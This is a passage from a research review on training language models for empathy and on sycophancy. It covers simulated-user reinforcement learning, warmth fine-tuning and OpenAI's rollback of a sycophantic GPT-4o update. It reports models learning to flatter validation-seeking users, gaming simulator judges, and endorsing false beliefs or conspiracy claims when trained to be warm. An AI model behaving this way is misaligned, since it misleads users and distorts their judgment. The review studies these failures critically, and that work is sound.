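People's preferences may be less of a problem than the rules developers give automated graders. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences. In the set with the largest effect, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

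Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with an automated grader. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The effect is modest, and it concerns agreement rather than understanding.

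Much less evidence supports the other claim, that preference training weakens emotional reasoning. The closest result is the fall in well-timed grounding acts, but a model could reason well about someone's feelings and still have learned not to ask questions. No experiment here measures a model's understanding of hidden emotion just before and just after preference training.

*The Thinking Therapist* (2025) also provides evidence that preference training itself isn't at fault. It compares models trained to deliver a form of psychotherapy. Models trained only to imitate good examples scored lowest for therapeutic empathy, with one version averaging 4.72. Models trained on preferences averaged about 5.7, and the original instruction-tuned models scored in between. A scale of therapeutic empathy may reward manner too, but the result shows that preference training can improve supportive replies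 when the preferences suit the task. What models learn from it seems to depend mostly on what the raters value and how much of the conversation they see.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model may reply poorly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. In the first case it needs new training data, while in the second a prompt or a small amount of training may be enough. EICAP can't distinguish the two cases because its score is low in both.

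A better experiment would use the same conversations to test both. Sabour and colleagues already separate emotional understanding from its application in EmoBench, and researchers could extend this idea to open-ended replies. They would give a model each conversation under four conditions, with these expected results:

| Condition | Knowledge is missing | Knowledge is unused | Model can't turn a correct reading into a good reply |
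|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a direct question about what the user feels and why | Poor | Good | Good |
| Reply with no hint | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Reply after a general instruction to consider the user's feelings | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Reply after being told the feeling and its cause | Good | Good | Poor |

The conversations should come in pairs that end with the same message but need different replies. For example, a user might write "The test came back positive" after saying they have been trying for a baby for three years, or after saying they are seventeen and terrified. A model that congratulates everyone would be right in half of the conversations. If researchers gave credit only when both replies in a pair were right, it would score zero, and so would any other model that gives the same reply to both messages.

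The judges would need to grade strictly on how well a response fits the situation, without giving credit for warmth. Ideally, they would include people who had been in the situation themselves, since outside raters may reward a caring tone.

A training experiment could then show what instruction tuning adds. Researchers would train three copies of one base model. The first would get general instructions, and the second would get the same set with some instructions replaced by emotional support conversations. The third would get the same data as the second, but with the supporters' replies swapped between people who have different problems, so that the replies keep their manner but no longer fit the person's problem. If the second and third copies did equally well on the paired conversations, the support conversations would have taught the model only the manner of the replies.

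If a few hundred examples were enough to bring the model's unprompted replies up to the level it reached with a general instruction, the training would probably have brought out existing knowledge. Nazar and Asgari recommend using probes to check whether training changed what the model represents or only how it scores the answers. The models that Yang and colleagues studied would be suitable for these tests because their developers published the training recipes and a copy of each model from every training stage.

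Simpler experiments suggest that models leave some of their knowledge unused. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) tested ways to get Qwen3-8B to respond to reluctant counselling clients without arguing with them. Instructing the model to do this made its replies more attuned to the client than the original model's in 81% of comparisons, compared with 61% for the best preference training and 52% for imitating good examples. The model evidently could write such replies already. But the instruction told it how to treat the client, so the test shows little about whether it could have worked this out for itself.

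The instruction that Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 had a more mixed effect, bringing out the model's ability to ask questions but much less of the judgment about when to ask them. They conclude that it barely improved the match with human supporters. That seems too harsh for follow-up questions, where κ rose from 0.12 to 0.26 and people reached only 0.36. But with the instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about one and a half times as often as people did, and its clarifying questions matched theirs no better than chance.

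## Can training aimed at these capacities supply them?

If models don't use everything they know about feelings, training them directly on emotional tasks should help. Researchers first trained models on such tasks with the right answers. More recently, they have had the model talk to a simulated user, a language model that plays a person and reports how each reply makes that person feel. They reward the model being trained when the simulated person ends up feeling better. This method has produced much larger gains, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned from it.

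### Learning from examples

Early attempts seriously weakened models' general abilities. In *Both Matter*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 88 datasets for 15 tasks, such as naming emotions, finding their causes and writing empathetic replies, and trained two models, both now obsolete, on about 268,000 examples. When they adjusted all the weights of Llama 2, its accuracy on tasks such as emotion recognition rose from 20% to 46%. But its score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 47% to 24%, about the level expected from guessing, and its general reasoning score fell from 34% to 14%.

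This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training changes weights that also hold older skills. Mixing 5,000 general examples into the training did not help Llama 2. The other model, Flan-T5, lost much less. Its knowledge score fell from 49% to 44%.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy adds eight small LoRA corrections, with a router that decides how much of each to use. The output of a layer becomes:

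output = *W* × *x* + *β*₁ × *B*₁ × *A*₁ × *x* + … + *β*₈ × *B*₈ × *A*₈ × *x*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* is the original weights, each *B* × *A* is a correction, and each *β* is the router's setting for that correction. Training also includes general questions and penalizes the router for any nonzero *β* on them. The model therefore answers a chemistry question with almost no correction to its original weights. With this method, Llama 2 scored 77% on the emotion tasks and kept a knowledge score of 46%. A single ordinary LoRA correction did nearly as well on emotion (75%) but lowered the knowledge score to 37%, so the router mainly protected general ability.

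Zhao and colleagues' remedy does more to prevent forgetting than to supply emotional intelligence. They took the test questions from the same datasets as the training examples and scored replies by how many words each shared with a reference reply. The remedy also separates emotional inputs from general ones, which works badly for messages that are both, such as "Anyway, it's fine. Can you help me write the announcement?"

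Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, used far fewer examples but included the reasoning behind each answer. They had a language model play both patient and therapist, then turned the conversations into 3,013 multiple-choice questions with explanations. They trained four small models on these and tested them on EmoBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

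| Model | Understanding emotions, before | After | Choosing a response, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 | 15.5 | 40.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for Mistral after training (20.5 and 60.0), but both sets show the same pattern: Mistral and Llama improved, while the two models that started with higher scores did not. Llama's original 13% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format. Sreedar and colleagues mention that training made the models' formatting more reliable. Much of Llama's gain, and perhaps some of Mistral's, may therefore come from learning the answer format.

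### A simulated user as the teacher

In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built simulated users that show a model how someone reacts to its replies, which a multiple-choice question can't do. Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. After every reply, the language model playing the user reasons through how this person would take it, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the next message to match the new mood. Their test, the Sentient Benchmark, consists of 100 supportive conversations, and a model's score is the average final emotion score.

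Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose assistant, talk to simulated users in 500 scenarios for up to ten turns each. The reward was:

reward = final emotion score / 100

A conversation that ended with the user's score at 64 therefore received a reward of 0.64. Reinforcement learning then made the replies in high-reward conversations more likely. Wang and colleagues tried two algorithms. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces replies that do better than predicted. GRPO has the model attempt the same scenario several times and reinforces the replies in attempts that score above the group's average.

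They also ran each algorithm with and without written reasoning, in which the model had to think about the user's feelings and choose a strategy before replying. A conversation counts as failed in the table if its final emotion score was below 10.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Failed | Casual chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
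| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO with written reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 | – | – |

The improvement is very large, and performance fell only slightly in mathematics and not at all in code, whereas Llama 2 showed forgetting. Written reasoning added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO, and the smaller gain could easily be chance in a test of 100 conversations. A language model judging the PPO versions' replies rated the one with written reasoning better at identifying what the user needed, and the one without it better at practical suggestions.

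Training improved casual chat less than supportive conversation. The best trained model nearly equalled GPT-4o in supportive conversations but scored 19 points lower in casual ones, even though simulated users scored both. Its new skill seems fairly specific to the kind of conversation it practised.

Wang and colleagues then tried more demanding simulated users, who revealed fewer feelings and accepted the model's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. Training with these users worked worse. Even when tested on the demanding users, the PPO model with written reasoning scored 44.7 after training with them and 59.6 after training with the easier ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This is a problem for teaching models to notice hidden emotion, because someone who writes "it's fine" and changes the subject is a reserved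 user.

Training also changed the model's tactics. The model praised users more, and when trained with written reasoning and PPO, it used what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy" about eight times as often. Advice stayed rare, but its average effect on the user's emotion score went from about −4 to slightly positive. The model seems to have learned something about when to give advice, at least to these users.

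### Reasoning from facts to a reply

RLVER lets the model decide what to reason about, whereas *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prescribes steps based on appraisal theory. Before replying, the EmoLLM model sets out the facts of the situation and what the user needs. From these it infers how the user appraises the situation, then the resulting emotion, and finally a strategy for the reply.

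In the conversation about the promotion, the model would note the sister's silence and the need for an announcement, leave open who is responsible, infer both pride and hurt, and decide to write the draft without thanking the whole family.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on dialogues with added information about emotions, and on examples of this reasoning from a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user. After each reply, the model took the user's perspective and predicted how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisal and emotion. A judge model rewarded plausible predictions, factual reliability and good reasoning, and penalised unnecessary deliberation.

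The next table compares results in everyday emotional conversations and in conversations about academic peer reviews. Success is the percentage of conversations that reached their goal, and appropriateness is a rating from 1 to 5.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Success, emotional | Appropriateness, emotional | Success, peer review | Appropriateness, peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 3.84 | 83.4 | 3.83 |
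| Prompted to follow the same steps | 91.0 | 4.10 | 86.0 | 3.82 |
| Trained with RLVER | 91.1 | 4.10 | 86.6 | 3.81 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1 | 4.92 | 96.2 | 3.95 |
| EmoLLM without the prescribed steps | 86.4 | 4.57 | 92.1 | 3.68 |

EmoLLM's clearest gains are in appropriateness in emotional conversations and success in peer-review conversations. The original model already succeeded in 89% of emotional conversations, leaving little room for improvement, and asking it to follow the prescribed steps did about as well as RLVER. Removing the steps lowered all four scores, so they seem to help.

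Factual accuracy fell after the first stage of training, from 87.5% to 76.1% in medical conversations, then rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning. The reward included factual reliability, so the rise shows that developers can protect accuracy if they train for it, not that emotional reasoning makes a model more accurate.

A judge checking for plausibility might also approve reasoning that starts from a wrong guess, such as that the sister is jealous. In CAREBench, most models' own explanations made their estimates worse, so it would be worth testing EmoLLM's appraisals against those of people who lived through the events.

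### Rewarding the right turn

A single reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for individual turns. Its benchmark has 2,222 scenarios in which a model talks to a simulated user. Zhao and colleagues used the name EIBENCH in 2024 for a different collection of 88 datasets, made up of fixed tasks with reference answers.

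The scenarios come in four types. In Support, the model comforts someone after a bad event. In Repair, it makes up for its own mistake. In Charm, it gets to know a stranger. In Defense, a user pressures it to do something it shouldn't, such as refund a purchase after the deadline, and the model has to refuse while keeping the user reasonably calm.

The simulated user keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for trust in the model. Each scenario specifies a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure, which correspond to final scores of 0, +100 and −100. During training, each turn also gets its own small reward:

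turn reward = (fall in negative emotion + rise in trust) / 200

Suppose three replies in a conversation score 0.05, −0.02 and 0.03. Zhu and colleagues subtract the average, 0.02, which leaves 0.03, −0.04 and 0.01. They multiply these by 15 and add each result to the learning signal for the whole conversation. If that signal is +0.5, the replies get +0.95, −0.10 and +0.65, so training discourages the poor reply even though the conversation went well. Because the adjustments add up to zero, they move credit between replies without changing the total for the conversation.

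Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with the full method, but only to −4.9 without turn rewards and to +10.0 without subtracting the average. Scores on science questions, code and instruction following barely changed, but competition mathematics scores fell by 2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 4 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

In a refund case, the original 8B model repeated the policy almost word for word, and the customer got angrier. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, learned that a feature was missing, and offered to report it and give a credit. This is good customer service if the model is authorised to give credits. But the score depends only on the simulated customer's anger and trust, so it neither directly checks whether the credit arrives nor penalises a model for giving in and granting the refund.

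### Has the model learned to please?

In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users and scored their reactions in both training and testing, though the scenarios differed. Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable", by analogy with mathematics, where a program can check an answer. But an emotion score is one language model's estimate of how an imaginary person feels, which nobody can check in this way. A model could therefore raise its score by understanding people better or by learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

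Comparing the two projects suggests that a good part of the gain depends on the training environment. RLVER trained a small Qwen model with the same kind of simulated users that the Sentient Benchmark uses, and the model's score on that benchmark rose by 66 points. Zhu and colleagues trained a slightly newer Qwen model with a different simulator and different scenarios, and its score rose by only 12 points, from 16.3 to 28.7. The comparison is rough because the models and methods also differ.

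Zhu and colleagues' results also show some dependence on the simulator. Their trained 32B model scored +28.7 with the simulator used in training, higher than any of the 15 models on the leaderboard. With a new simulator, it scored +18.9, behind seven of those models. That is still well above its original +5.8, so some of what it learned carries over. It also improved on the third version of EQ-Bench, which uses a different format and judge.

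The most direct evidence that models learn to please users comes from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They noticed that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model being trained can't see which users these are, so it could try to identify them or just reassure everybody more readily.

To find out, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way, varying the share of validation-seeking users from 0 to 50%. They then gave it 1,000 posts in which people asked Reddit whether they had behaved badly. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before this training, the model told 34% of those posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training with no validation-seeking users left that figure unchanged, and each 10-point increase in their share raised it by 3–4 points.

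Explicitly asking for honesty made little difference. After training with validation-seekers, the share of posters the model excused rose by 11 points among those who asked for honesty and by 13 points among those who made no request.

The researchers used signal detection theory to separate the model's ability to tell the two groups apart from its general readiness to take a poster's side:

discrimination = *z*(share of blameless posters endorsed) − *z*(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

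threshold = −½ × [*z*(share of blameless posters endorsed) + *z*(share of at-fault posters endorsed)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless and 34% of at-fault posters, which gives a discrimination of 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69 and a threshold of about 0.07. If training raised those shares to 75% and 48% (invented figures, but close to the real ones), discrimination would barely change, at 0.72, but the threshold would fall to −0.31. Essentially, the researchers found that the trained models could still distinguish at-fault posters from blameless ones but were more likely to endorse both.

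When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model learned to endorse at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters. So if user satisfaction is the reward, a model that is better at working out what people want may just flatter those who want validation.

Five of the six usable published models that others had trained for empathy also excused more at-fault posters who had asked for honesty than their original versions did. The five included RLVER's, though the increase with GRPO was only 3–6 points. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so this comparison can't show what caused the increase. The controlled experiment establishes the cause, but only for small models and judgments of blame.

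RLVER's gain may not all be flattery. Training without validation-seeking users left the model's readiness to excuse people unchanged, so developers can avoid this problem by choosing the simulated users more carefully. They would also need to test for it specifically, because EQ-Bench 3 and two standard measures of sycophancy and validation mostly missed it.

### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

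A reward from a simulated user is only as good as the simulation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that their emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with an established questionnaire about helping relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a real client, after reading the thoughts it had generated as the user, so the correlation mainly shows that the model is consistent. The researchers also asked four people to judge, in 100 conversations, whether the user's mood should rise or fall, and the simulator agreed with them 85% of the time on average. This is better evidence, but it concerns only the direction of a single change.

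In a larger check by Zhu and colleagues, 42 people played the users and made 4,416 pairwise comparisons of models. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with that of the main simulator, Qwen3-Max, and at 0.70 with that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, excluding each simulator's rating of itself. Simulators evidently predict reasonably well which models people prefer.

Models that play the user or judge the responses also favour themselves. Qwen3-Max ranked third when it played the user but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second by its own judgment but tenth by Qwen3-Max's. Another benchmark, *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), reduces this risk by requiring the simulated user, the tested model and the judge to come from different model families. By contrast, in EMPA, a benchmark described in *MICA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro both plays the distressed user and judges the result.

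A simulator can also rank models well and still behave unlike a person. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than real ones and more interested in a relationship with the chatbot from the start. In real conversations, sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other at the next turn, but in simulated ones, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A model trained only in simulation could therefore be trained on few examples of the mutually reinforcing sycophancy that occurs with real people.

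Using a more capable model to play the user may not help. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some leading assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at imitating customers in shop and airline conversations, probably because they are too agreeable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate people did much better. In *FIGS*, changing the simulated user hardly affected the tested models' rates of sycophancy, but their failures on the benchmark's other measure rose steeply with stronger simulators.

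The main results for RLVER, EmoLLM and Zhu and colleagues' training method all come from simulated users and automated judges, which is the most important gap in the evidence. The 42 people in Zhu and colleagues' study compared the 15 leaderboard models but not the trained ones. A simulator that ranks ordinary models much as people do may be less reliable for a model trained over thousands of conversations to satisfy a simulator. In a convincing test, people would talk about their own lives with the original and trained models, without knowing which was which, and report how they felt afterwards and again some weeks later.

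### Old knowledge or new skill?

These models changed quickly. Zhu and colleagues' smaller model needed 250 training steps and about 29 hours on eight graphics processors. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model already shows occasionally, so fast progress suggests that the model could produce many of the better replies before training. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fully succeeded in 2% of its Sentient Benchmark conversations. If it tried each scenario eight times at that rate, it would succeed at least once in about 15% of them. Partial improvements also earn partial rewards, so training can reinforce better replies even in conversations that fall short of full success.

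The Reddit experiment supports the same conclusion. Training changed how readily the model took people's side but barely changed how well it could tell who was at fault. It seems to have changed the model's habits more than its ability, though judging blame is not the same as understanding emotion.

EmoLLM's results are more mixed. In emotional conversations, prompting the original model to follow the steps achieved about two-thirds of the full method's gain in success (2.3 of 3.4 points) but only about a quarter of its gain in appropriateness (0.26 of 1.08). Choosing the best of several replies from the original model lowered appropriateness slightly. Training may therefore have added something the model couldn't easily do before, or it may have taught the model a style the judges like.

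Much of the gain probably comes from latent knowledge, and some of the rest from better timing, as with RLVER's advice. To help settle this, researchers could ask the models directly about hidden emotions and their causes before and after such training, as well as judge their replies.

Some larger models may not start with the same deficit. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 79.9 on the Sentient Benchmark without RLVER, although OpenAI may have used something similar privately. Size alone doesn't explain this score, since Qwen2.5-72B, with ten times as many parameters as the model in RLVER, scored only 19.1, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8. Something in OpenAI's later training evidently made a large difference, but the score doesn't show whether the model became more perceptive or just more pleasing.

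The largest model trained in these projects has 32 billion parameters, so the projects provide no direct evidence about the most capable systems. Zhu and colleagues' leaderboard suggests that such systems could still get better at refusing a request while staying on good terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and most of the others did well at comforting people, but all 15 models left the simulated user worse off on average in Defense, which tests this kind of refusal. Training raised the 8B model's Defense score from −21.4 to +0.2.

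## Does training for warmth make a model less reliable?

Training with simulated users changes what a model says to someone who is upset. A simpler method trains the model to imitate friendlier versions of ordinary answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this method made models wrong more often, especially when the user was sad, even though it should change only how they phrase their answers.

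### The warmth experiment

They retrained five models that newer ones have since replaced: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-4o. For training examples, they picked 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 replies in these conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same.

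To check whether retraining had made the models' replies warmer, the researchers used a score that compares how probable a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". People also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer.

Each model then answered 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 that tested whether it would promote conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker, while the warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea.

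The researchers also added a sentence to some questions, giving the user's mood, their relationship with the model, what was at stake, or a false belief about the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
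| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range must describe the worse combinations of model and question, because the largest average increase on any test was 8.6 points, on the medical one. The average increases are still serious because the original models were wrong only 4–35% of the time, depending on the test. Relative to those rates, errors rose by about 60% on average.

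The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. But their error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user expressed no belief, so extra agreement probably accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points in the table.

### Was warmth the cause?

Retraining can damage a model whatever examples are used, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

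The most important check trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to sound cold. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than those of the original models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect, though accuracy fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

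In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree. They point out that nobody had trained a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They did this with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table averages their results on three tests that both studies used (trivia, misconceptions and medicine).

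| Model | Change in accuracy with original replies (points) | With warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, so for small models much of the loss seems to come from the training itself. But the experiment is a weak test of the larger claim that warmth makes models less reliable. Two of the three tests were multiple choice, so the models could not soften their answers. On trivia, where they wrote their own answers, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more than the versions trained on the original replies, though the warm version of DeepSeek lost 9 points fewer. The models were also all small, whereas the cold versions in the earlier study had at least 32 billion parameters. Both findings could be right if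 small models forget things whatever replies they imitate and larger ones lose accuracy mainly from warmth.

Shi and colleagues' own second experiment suggests that warmth does some harm. They had GPT-4o answer 4,803 new prompts in two ways, either warmly throughout or in a tone that matched the task. The matched tone was direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. In the next table, "Honesty" is the percentage of cases in which a model under pressure stayed truthful and consistent with its own beliefs. "Empathy" is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to counselling questions.

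| Model | Honesty before | After warm replies | After matched tone | Empathy before | After warm replies | After matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

All three models were less honest after being trained to be warm in every reply than after being trained to match their tone to the task. The prompts were identical, so the difference can't be due to topic. But training on the firm replies may have changed more than tone, because those replies were also examples of how to contradict someone.

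The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is still unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that messages combining a factual question with a personal disclosure may be rare.

### Would understanding the user help?

These experiments mostly test warmth. Someone who favours emotional intelligence as a target could reply that if a sad user had a false belief about their medication, a model that understood the user would see that they needed correcting and find a kind way to do it. On this view, the warm models failed because they had learned to be kind without learning to understand the user.

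The reply is plausible, but it needs evidence from a model trained for both understanding and truthfulness, with each measured separately. Shi and colleagues provide partial evidence. Their matched-tone training made all three models slightly better at resisting the user's opinion, but the models still went along with it more than 90% of the time. The training also assigned a tone to each source of prompts, so the models did not need to work out what a particular person felt.

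Another of their experiments rewarded something closer to understanding. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge model scored how well the analysis captured the user's point of view, how well the reply expressed care, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Suppose a reply scores 1.0 for expression and 0.8 for meeting the need, but the analysis scores only 0.2:

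3 / (1/1.0 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 3 / 7.25 ≈ 0.41

The ordinary average would be 0.67, so this method makes it harder for warm phrasing to compensate for a misreading.

After training, the model's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%, while its score on common misconceptions stayed at 77%. The honesty test has only 125 items, so its drop amounts to seven or eight answers, and the results come from a single training run. Rewarding replies that a judge rated as understanding didn't make this model more truthful. The judge gave some credit for accuracy but never checked the replies against a correct answer.

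EmoLLM probably comes closest to training both together, since its reward covered appraisal and factual reliability. But no users said whether the model had understood them, so the reply remains a reasonable hypothesis that these studies haven't properly tested.

There is better evidence that current models can be kind and truthful at once when prompted to. *FIGS* tests models over five exchanges with a persistent simulated user, and scores giving in to the user separately from failing to acknowledge what the user shared. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in during 64% of conversations. A prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 7%, but the model then ignored or distorted the user's feelings in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. With a third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, Gemini gave in 25% of the time and handled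 feelings at least as well as it had with the ordinary prompt. GPT-6 Astra and two other models also improved with this third prompt.

The researchers tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, it shows that much of the conflict between warmth and truth comes from telling a model to prioritize only one of them.

Recognising an emotion can also lead a model to respond to the user's distress and fail to answer their question. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer.

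### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Training a widely used model on immediate approval can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

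The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, honesty wins:

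- honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If approval counts for half, the totals become 0.65 and 0.75, and training favours flattery, even though neither reply has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

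This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from changes to memory and other features. Its account of the user test is more telling because it reflects badly on the company's methods. People liked the model, so asking whether they liked it could not reveal the problem.

OpenAI responded by making sycophancy a formal part of its release tests and treating personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that the company still made ChatGPT sound warmer, more conversational and more emotionally aware in an update that November.

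### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the effects of flattery. The study first compared replies from eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human replies. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, their replies still supported that person in 51% of cases.

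Three experiments followed, with 2,405 Americans in total. Participants got advice about a conflict from a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how participants whose actions the model endorsed differed from the others.

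| Participants | Conflict | What else varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 801 | Imagined | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | Their own, in a live chat | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose actions the model had endorsed. Yet people rated the endorsing advice 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for more advice.

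The style of the reply made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A friendly endorsement had much the same effect as a robotic one. This supports the distinction between warmth and sycophancy, at least for the person receiving the advice, because the content of the reply affected their judgment. It also means developers can't fix sycophancy by making a chatbot sound colder.

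The experiments have two main weaknesses. First, they included no neutral advice for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Second, nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, since the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but people may care less about a conflict they have only read about.

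### Measuring reliance on a chatbot

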